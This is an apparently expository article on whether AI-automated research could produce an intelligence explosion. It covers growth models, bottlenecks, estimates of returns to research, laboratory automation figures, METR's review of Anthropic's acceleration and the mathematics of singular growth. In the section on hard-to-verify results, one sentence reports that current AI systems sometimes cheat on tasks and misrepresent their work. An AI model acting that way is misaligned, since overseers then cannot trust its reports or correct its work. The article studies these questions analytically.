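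Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He therefore accepts there may be a ceiling, and disagrees with the sceptics mainly about its height. At the low end of his range, the maximum is 32 times the present speed. That would be an intelligence explosion, but six weeks at that speed would bring less than four years of ordinary progress, which is far from unbounded. He sees a 10 to 40 per cent chance that efficiency gains multiply effective training computing by at least 100,000 within a year on fixed hardware. The low ceilings implied by the manufacturing estimates seem implausible to him, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as running smaller experiments and stopping failed ones early. Nobody has tested these judgements near the relevant scale.

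### Computing for training, and data

A new AI system also needs computing power for its main training run. If companies stopped adding chips for training, all further gains in capability would have to come from better algorithms, which might also improve more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has depended on growth in computing power. They cite estimates that the efficiency of the main phase of training improves about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some discoveries may therefore help only in larger training runs.

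The reply is that better algorithms substitute for training hardware. GovAI's paper adds that companies can keep improving a model after its main training run. Nobody yet knows how far either method can go without more hardware.

A shortage of data is a more immediate worry. GovAI's paper reports that, after 2028, the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Companies also train AI systems on examples of expert work, but experts may struggle to produce useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

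In mathematics and programming, AI developers have partly avoided the shortage of data by having a model make many attempts and learn from those that succeed. AI research suits this method, because an AI system can change a training program, run it and measure whether it improved. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets systems learn more from the same data. In subjects such as biology, feedback from the real world is slower, noisier and more expensive. So a shortage of data seems more likely to limit what the resulting systems can do in other fields than to stop the loop.

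### Judgement about which research to pursue

The standard model treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the strange implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If AI systems lack the judgement to choose promising research, running more copies may not help much.

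Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. As α rises, human researchers can concentrate on what remains, but those tasks still limit the total. If AI labour on the automated tasks were unlimited, research effort would exceed what the human researchers could achieve alone by a factor of

(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks, about 370 times at 90 per cent and more than 130,000 times at 99 per cent. Human judgement could therefore be a severe bottleneck for partly automated research and a mild one soon afterwards.

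Those limits assume unlimited AI labour, but the hardware is fixed. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing must be spread over more work. Acceleration sustains itself only if both the range of tasks and efficiency grow fast enough, meaning that a measure of returns is above 1 for each. Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both estimates are uncertain enough that either true value could be below 1. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of them, which suggests that it is a more likely obstacle than tasks only people can do. But the model leaves out computing for experiments and training. It also assumes that each one per cent of technical progress removes the same percentage of the remaining human-only tasks. If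 one kind of judgement could never be automated, α would stop rising and the ceiling would stay where it was.

There is some evidence that AI systems can acquire this judgement. GovAI's paper cites studies in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. The gains from better judgement could also be large. Forethought's note reports a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but they suggest that the speed of progress could depend heavily on whether AI systems acquire this judgement.

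### Results that are hard to verify

An AI system can learn quickly from its mistakes only if it gets feedback that identifies them. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster. A new architecture, the basic design of a neural network, is much harder to check because its advantages may appear only after a large training run. Current AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. If people have to check millions of claimed improvements, their time could limit how fast AI improves.

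The main reply is that AI research has unusually clear measures of success, so AI systems could do much of the checking too. Davidson adds that not every kind of research has to speed up. Cheaper experiments, better use of existing models or better training data might each be enough to produce a much better AI system. Under the constant-elasticity formula with σ below 1, by contrast, the slowest part of research limits overall progress. Perhaps the most important disagreement about bottlenecks is which of these descriptions fits AI research better, and there is little direct evidence on it.

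### A growth spurt that stalls

If the chain is the better description, the loop could accelerate for a while and then stall without any shortage of outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. In their example, an AI system depends on two processes, and the computing costs of the two add up:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, and overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2. Suppose A1 and A2 both start at 2, so each process accounts for half the cost and A is 1. If AI can improve only the second process, a tenfold increase in A2, to 20, raises A to about 1.8. Another tenfold increase raises A only to 1.98, and no further improvement to the second process can raise it above 2.

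As AI improves the second process, the elasticity on this part of the loop falls. At first, a one per cent improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After the hundredfold improvement, the same one per cent gain raises overall efficiency by only 0.01 per cent, because the second process now accounts for very little of the cost. The feedback returns only if AI also begins to improve the first process.

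A spurt could still be very large. If the process that AI can't improve accounted for only 1 per cent of the cost at the start, overall efficiency could rise almost a hundredfold before levelling off. But some parts of the software have little room to improve. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most double its performance, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so.

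### Acceleration in narrow capabilities

The narrow capabilities that improve algorithms might also keep accelerating while the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy lag behind. According to Cunningham and colleagues, broad capabilities accelerate too only if the elasticities around the loop add up to more than 1 and the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities remains strong enough.

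Suppose the loop total is 1.1, so algorithmic efficiency is accelerating. Suppose also that each one per cent rise in efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent, perhaps because the systems lack data on practical work. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, so their growth slows even while algorithmic efficiency accelerates.

GovAI's paper names mathematics and cyber operations as fields in which AI might far surpass people long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. Such a narrow acceleration would not be near-unbounded growth in AI capabilities as a whole, but it could still be dangerous, since very capable hacking systems could do serious damage on their own.

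### Thorstad's and Chollet's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the speed and extent of what would follow. One of his objections is that bottlenecks limit the gains. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm can run faster but the rest cannot, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times as fast. This assumes that no step can replace any other. Tadepalli allows some substitution and gets a limit of about 370 times at 90 per cent automation. The objection is therefore correct in principle, but its strength depends heavily on how easily steps can replace one another (σ).

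Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they could design, since Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines.

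François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that civilisation rather than any individual mind produces new technology. On this view, better brains would change little. In the AI Podcast Clips interview *François Chollet*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real, but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

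Yudkowsky answered the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute). Against the claim that no single system could outdo a civilisation, he cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the game of Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. The example is impressive, but a program can tell who has won at Go just by applying the rules, so Go is the kind of problem on which AI should do best.

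Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think a thousand times faster but get no new physical experiments. He guessed that progress might be only fifty times as fast, so he too was allowing for a substantial bottleneck. The table's figure for a σ of 1 is a little lower, at 32 times.

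Many of Thorstad's and Chollet's objections already have a place in the growth model.

| Objection | Raised by | Place in the growth model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good ideas become harder to find | Thorstad and Chollet | β |
| More minds are harder to coordinate | Chollet | λ, roughly |
| A scarce input holds back the others | Thorstad and Chollet | σ, in versions with several inputs |
| Capability grows more slowly than computing | Thorstad | only in versions that separate capability from efficiency |
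| Rapid growth rarely lasts | Thorstad | none, if the exponents stay constant |
| Physical limits | Thorstad | none |
| Intelligence depends on its surroundings | Chollet | none |
| Other forces react against the process | Chollet | none |

An objection that can be expressed in the model becomes a question of measurement. Chollet was right that feedback loops are common and usually do not explode, but the lack of explosion also follows from the model whenever r is below 1. He also claimed that such loops cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. MIRI replied by citing the growth of the world economy, which refutes that claim. This example does not show that a loop's growth rate can increase, because exponential growth is only the borderline case in which the rate stays constant.

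Thorstad's objection about capability rests on a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in performance. He challenged his opponents to find a plausible measure that rises exponentially. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, now has such a measure. The length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete half the time has doubled every four to seven months. This shows that linear progress is no longer the general rule, but not that AI is improving faster than its inputs, because computing has also grown exponentially.

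The objection that rapid growth rarely lasts is harder to answer. Thorstad recalls a well-known model from 1960, in which world population grew faster and faster until it became infinite in 2026. The pattern had held for decades, but then birth rates changed and growth slowed. Similarly, λ, β and σ might have favourable values today and different ones after AI has improved a thousandfold. Measuring them more precisely now would not settle this. The objection is stronger against near-unbounded growth than against an intelligence explosion, which needs the favourable values to last for only a few years' worth of progress.

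Chollet's point about surroundings matters less for the loop itself than for what AI could then do in the physical world, because the surroundings of AI research are mostly digital. His remaining objection, that other forces would react and suppress the process, could cover anything from regulation to sabotage by a rival. Cunningham and colleagues also think that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the deployment of AI, even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met. But such a reaction would be less likely if a government did nothing because it expected one.

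## How strong the loop is today

With AI doing all the research on fixed hardware, progress would keep accelerating only if r, the returns to research, were above 1. Economists can't observe r directly, so they infer it by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of the effort behind it. Their estimates depend heavily on what they count as effort.

### Estimating r from two growth rates

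Since r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, economists can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, by the growth rate of research effort, g_R:

r = g_A ÷ g_R

The growth rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that triples in a year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. If efficiency quadruples while research effort doubles, r is ln 4 ÷ ln 2, which is 2. The formula is exact only when progress is steady. Cunningham and colleagues think past progress was smooth enough to use it, but they don't expect progress to stay that smooth if AI starts to speed up research substantially.

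They collected published estimates of both growth rates. One study found that the efficiency of pretraining, the main phase of training, triples every year. Two others covered everything that goes into a model and found growth of 3.5 times and 10 times a year. On the other side of the ratio, staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The table shows r for different pairings of these figures.

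| Growth in efficiency per year | Measure of research effort | Growth in effort per year | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | staff | 2.5 times | 1.2 |
| 3 times | chips | 3.3 times | 0.9 |
| 10 times | chips | 3.3 times | 1.9 |

These are illustrations, not estimates, because they combine figures from different studies and periods. All the figures come from published work, and the results fall on both sides of the threshold.

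Research uses both staff and chips, so Cunningham and colleagues average the two growth rates, weighting each by its share of research spending. They reason that a company minimising costs will shift spending towards whichever input brings more progress per pound, until an extra pound spent on either brings the same progress. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that weight, and with efficiency tripling each year, r is almost exactly 1.

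### Earlier estimates

Earlier researchers applied the same idea to particular kinds of software, and Tadepalli collects their results. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied computer chess and got 0.83. Eth and Davidson compared how quickly efficiency had doubled in several fields with how quickly research inputs had grown, and got a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025) used data on computer vision, which teaches machines to recognise images. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made separate estimates for vision and language models.

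| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

(Tadepalli calculated the range for chess from the standard error.) Most of the ranges include 1. The estimate for language models is the most relevant to the present loop, and its whole range is above 1, but it doesn't account for a shortage of computing for experiments. Giving computing a weight of about two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill do, lowers the effective value to about 0.6. So the most favourable figure in the table holds only if researchers can easily do without more computing, and Whitfill and Wu could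 not settle whether they can.

### The 15 per cent threshold

All these estimates describe what would happen after full automation. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

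Each effect is an elasticity. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Because an ECI point represents a proportional gain in capability, the calculation uses the exponential of the score.

They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute. This assumes that doubling efficiency adds as much to a model's score as doubling its training compute, about 4.5 points.

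For acceleration to sustain itself, the remaining quantity then has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more ECI point has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Over 4.5 points, gains of 15 per cent compound to nearly a doubling of research effort. With r at 1, the next doubling of efficiency requires a doubling of effort.

To estimate the current value, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, a coding agent that can write and run programs with little supervision. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. The later Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card (Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at about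 fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. An average of 15 per cent would have required more than a ninefold gain.

The calculation is very rough. The fourfold figure comes from the staff's own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very probably too high. It also covers only people's productivity, whereas research effort includes computing, so total effort will have risen by less. Both problems suggest that the true average is below 9 per cent. But the average covers more than a year, and the latest points may have added much more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has been rising. They note, for example, that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

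The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate, because it depends on r. If r were 1.9, as in the third illustration above, one ECI point would need to add only 8 per cent, and the rough estimate of 9 per cent would be enough. If r were 0.9, the threshold would be 17 per cent. The value of r depends in turn on how fast research effort grows, which is changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this computing out of their measure of research effort because they don't know how much companies spend on it. Including it would make research effort grow faster, which would lower r unless efficiency growth had sped up too.

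They also describe a way to estimate the return from spending. Older studies of how models trade quality against quantity imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. To find the effect on total research effort, multiply this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For one point to raise total effort by 15 per cent, that share would have to be between half and all of research spending. Companies publish almost nothing about the share, but it would be surprising if it were already that large. This too suggests that the loop is below the threshold, although the quality estimates date from 2023 and may not apply to current models.

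### Measuring capability and efficiency separately

An ECI score does not distinguish between an AI system that can do more kinds of research and one that does the same research more efficiently. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper measures the two separately, with returns of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks.

The efficiency figure is a ratio of two growth rates, 0.92 ÷ 0.86. The 0.86 is the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories, equivalent to multiplying by about 2.4 each year. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four studies. Half the weight goes to a study of how fast the cost of running a model falls at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. That study found a 3.2-fold improvement each year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other three studies concern training. One of them, which includes only improvements that help small and large models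 equally, found a total gain of 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. This implies a yearly growth rate less than a tenth of that in the study of running costs.

The estimate of efficiency returns again depends heavily on how research effort is defined. Tadepalli also gives a growth rate for effort that includes computing for experiments, and using that rate would lower the estimate from 1.07 to 0.8.

To estimate the range of tasks AI can do, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Tasks become rarer in a regular pattern as they get longer, which implies that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before.

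Tadepalli fitted that pattern to only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and clear instructions, which much research lacks. It is unknown whether the pattern holds for research projects that last months, which matter most for full automation.

The uncertainty is therefore large, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for the range of tasks. Although 49 per cent of the simulations explode, Tadepalli warns against reading that share as the probability of an explosion. The simulations mainly show that the missing measurement is the speed of efficiency progress. None of the fifth with the slowest progress explode, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

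Tadepalli's result is consistent with the 9 per cent estimate. Cunningham and colleagues test whether the loop sustains itself today, while Tadepalli's condition concerns where the process would eventually end up if the exponents stayed the same. A loop too weak to sustain itself today could still pass the threshold as AI takes over more of the work.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish more direct signs of automation, though they choose and measure most of these themselves. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that its AI systems did 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic calculated this by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting each by staff time and rating how far AI had automated it. It has published the totals but not the categories or their ratings,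 so outsiders cannot check the totals.

OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it has reached the goal of an automated research intern. According to GovAI, this means that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. Anthropic has tested how well its models judge what to do next in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview chose better than the human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025.

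Anthropic's best-known figure on AI coding is in the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a figure that Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures don't show that research has become several times faster, because the share of code written or tasks done by AI doesn't measure acceleration.

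One reason is that the rest of the work still takes time. If writing code took up 30 per cent of a researcher's day and AI did all of it instantly, the researcher would get only about 1.4 times as much done (1 ÷ 0.7). The Next Web reports that human review became the main constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code.

Extra code may also be worth little. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes the blog's guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. Another commenter objects to measuring the share of work done by AI at all, since having AI changes what work a company does. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in a few minutes, when it might have taken days by hand. The time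 saved looks enormous, but the gain to research is small if the display wasn't worth days of work.

The same problem affects Anthropic's 26 per cent. If Claude did all of that work without any staff time, and the rest took as long as before, staff would get through about 1.35 times as much. If more of one kind of research can partly make up for less of another, Tadepalli's formula gives up to about 2.2 times. AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, which could raise the total, while a shortage of computing power could lower it. The share helps track how far automation has gone, but it is compatible with either a small or a substantial acceleration.

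### Surveys and experiments

An alternative is to measure how much more people achieve with AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, academics and founders, and asked how much more value they created with AI rather than how much time they saved. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the self-reported gains as 1.4-fold to twofold. That is well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported, although the groups, tools and questions differed.

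Self-reports can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. On average, AI made them less productive. METR (2026) repeated the experiment but judged the new results unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and these may well be the people whom AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but could not say by how much.

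In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. If so, research may have sped up even if only a small share of the work is automated.

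### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from how fast the models improve, rather than from asking people about their productivity. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached this threshold, then invited METR to examine the claim. METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing internal data, including results from unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026.

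METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this version had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

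A faster pace could have many causes besides AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration across the industry on three of four measures. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This new method could have sped up progress even if AI had contributed nothing to research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered the evidence available before METR's investigation and thought the gains in researchers' productivity were probably too small to cause a large acceleration.

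METR had better data to separate the causes. It was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Staff told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, with people still in charge, so even partial automation seems to have had a large effect.

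Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team did not fully agree. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models. METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster.

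The result also relies on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. The estimated acceleration rose as Anthropic added newer models to the data, from at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 system card.

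METR's findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's statement in August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version of the risk report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to its safety policy.

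### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

Even if METR is right, a twofold acceleration doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute was still growing. A self-sustaining loop would keep going without that growth, which Anthropic has always had.

Researchers who go from using AI little to using it all day may double their pace once and then stay at the new rate. Over a single year, this would be hard to tell apart from the start of a continuing acceleration. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time, which is some evidence against a single jump, but we will only learn from later models whether the pace keeps rising.

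METR also reported informal polls in which Anthropic's staff put their productivity with the newest internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI. This need not conflict with a twofold acceleration. If labour and computing have equal weight in research, σ is 1 and λ is 0.5, then multiplying labour by 12 while computing stays the same raises research effort about 3.5-fold and the pace of progress about 1.9-fold. These values are only illustrative, but they show how a large gain in individual productivity can produce a much smaller gain in the pace of research.

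The polls are also relevant to the 15 per cent threshold, which concerns the value of the next ECI point rather than the average of past ones. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half as large a gain with Claude Mythos 5. Doubling labour productivity raises research effort by about 41 per cent if labour and computing are weighted equally, as before. That would exceed 15 per cent per point if the newest model were less than two and a half points better than Mythos 5. METR called the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers, so they cannot show that the loop has crossed the threshold. But they suggest that the 9 per cent average could already be out of date.

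## Whether growth could be near-unbounded

Even if the loop passes the threshold and progress starts to accelerate, the acceleration may not last long. The strong claim needs growth to continue through many orders of magnitude. "Near-unbounded" could mean any of three things:

- Growth is singular, so the model reaches infinity at a finite date.
- Growth is super-exponential. The percentage growth rate keeps rising past every fixed level, but capability is still finite on any given date.
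- Growth stops at a ceiling, but one many orders of magnitude above today's AI.

Ord shows that super-exponential growth and singular growth are different, and that singular growth is much harder to achieve. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also separates them. They are easy to confuse because super-exponential growth is always singular in the economists' models of AI research.

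### When a model reaches infinity

When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the Jones equation reduces to:

rate of improvement of A = k · A^m

Here k is a constant and m is 1+λ−β, so m is above 1 exactly when r, the returns to research, is above 1. Each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. In the earlier example, with m at 1.2, that finite time was 7.7 times the length of the first doubling. If m is only 1.01, each doubling takes just 0.7 per cent less time than the last, and the total is about 145 times the length of the first. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that as m gets closer to 1, the date at which the model reaches infinity moves further into the future, but it disappears only when m is exactly 1.

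If the rate of improvement is proportional to A · log(A), the percentage growth rate is proportional to log(A), which also rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. The value of A then squares at regular intervals. If A starts at 2 and squares every month, it goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion after five months. After seven months it has 39 digits. But it is finite at the end of every month, so it never reaches infinity.

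Singular growth can be much slower, for most of its history, than growth that is always finite. A process with an m of 1.2 whose first doubling also takes a month has grown only about a millionfold after 7.2 months, far less than the process that squares, but it reaches infinity two weeks later.

Ord distinguishes the two cases by adding up the time that the whole climb takes. If f(A) is the rate of improvement at level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(A). The time from the starting level A₀ to infinity is therefore:

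t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this "blow-up integral" is finite and f(A) is positive at every level on the way. For k · A^m with m above 1, the integral is A₀^(1−m) ÷ ((m−1)k), which is finite. For A · log(A), the time to reach a level A grows like log(log(A)), which rises extremely slowly but without limit, so the integral is infinite.

| Rate of improvement, in proportion to | Growth of A | Infinite at a finite date? |
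| --- | --- | --- |
| A | exponential | no |
| A · log(A) | double exponential | no |
| A · log(A) · log(log(A)) | triple exponential | no |
| A · log(A)² | singular | yes |
| A^1.001 | singular | yes |

The table shows that the gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow in these equations. Ord thinks that A · log(A), which falls in this gap, could still occur in practice. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log(A) because they learn a little from one another, then total progress is proportional to A · log(A). The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation for similar reasons and because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord accepts that growth could easily fall outside the gap if ideas got harder to find or researchers duplicated one another's work.

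### Progress in rounds

These equations treat progress as continuous, but AI research goes in rounds. Someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can do the next round of research. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps almost too short to notice. In AI research, a step could take months. Ord thinks other researchers have neglected the length of each step, called the generation time.

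If every round takes the same time, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gains are. Only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount. For example, if A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per month, it reaches infinity after one month. If growth instead happens in month-long rounds that each add A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million, and passes 10 trillion at the end of the sixth month. This is still super-exponential growth, and the fact that it isn't infinite would matter little in practice.

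A falling doubling time can therefore be misleading. In the sixth month of this example, A doubles more than 21 times, or about once every day and a half. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but A never reaches infinity because each generation still takes a month.

Singular growth becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter. Ord's theorem says that it occurs if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

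- The generation times have a finite sum. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The gains from all the rounds have an unlimited sum. This is the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date. If the gains have a finite sum, A never gets past that sum. But if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and together they take A past every finite level.

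Exceeding one condition by a huge margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose that successive rounds take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on. Their total time grows without limit, so growth is not singular even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. Suppose instead that the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. The times add up to about 101 months, while the gains still have no limit, so A reaches infinity within that time. Singular growth therefore depends mostly on how fast the rounds shorten, not on how large the improvements are.

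Growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time is an unusual case in continuous models. Ord concludes that it becomes the default once a model includes generation times, because it occurs whenever the gains grow fast enough but the generation time can't fall to zero.

### A singularity in four years, and one that never arrives

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described a process in which the rounds do get shorter. The cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that once AI did as much computer science work as humans, the cost would halve every two years, and the halving time would keep falling as the AI workforce grew.

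Ord uses a simpler version in which AI systems do all the work of improving computers. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, so there are infinitely many doublings within four years.

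Solomonoff's own equations also include spending. They reach infinity after 4.62 years if each year's spending would, at the initial price, buy as much capacity as the entire human computer science community. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid, but he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely in the 11-year case.

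Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, examined how far such assumptions could be weakened. His first assumption, which he thought surely too optimistic, was that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. But his equations still reached infinity if computing power grew only as the square of knowledge. If it grew in proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential. In a message quoted by Hanson (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, the programmer Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating more computers and people. The Jones equation represents these effects with β and λ.

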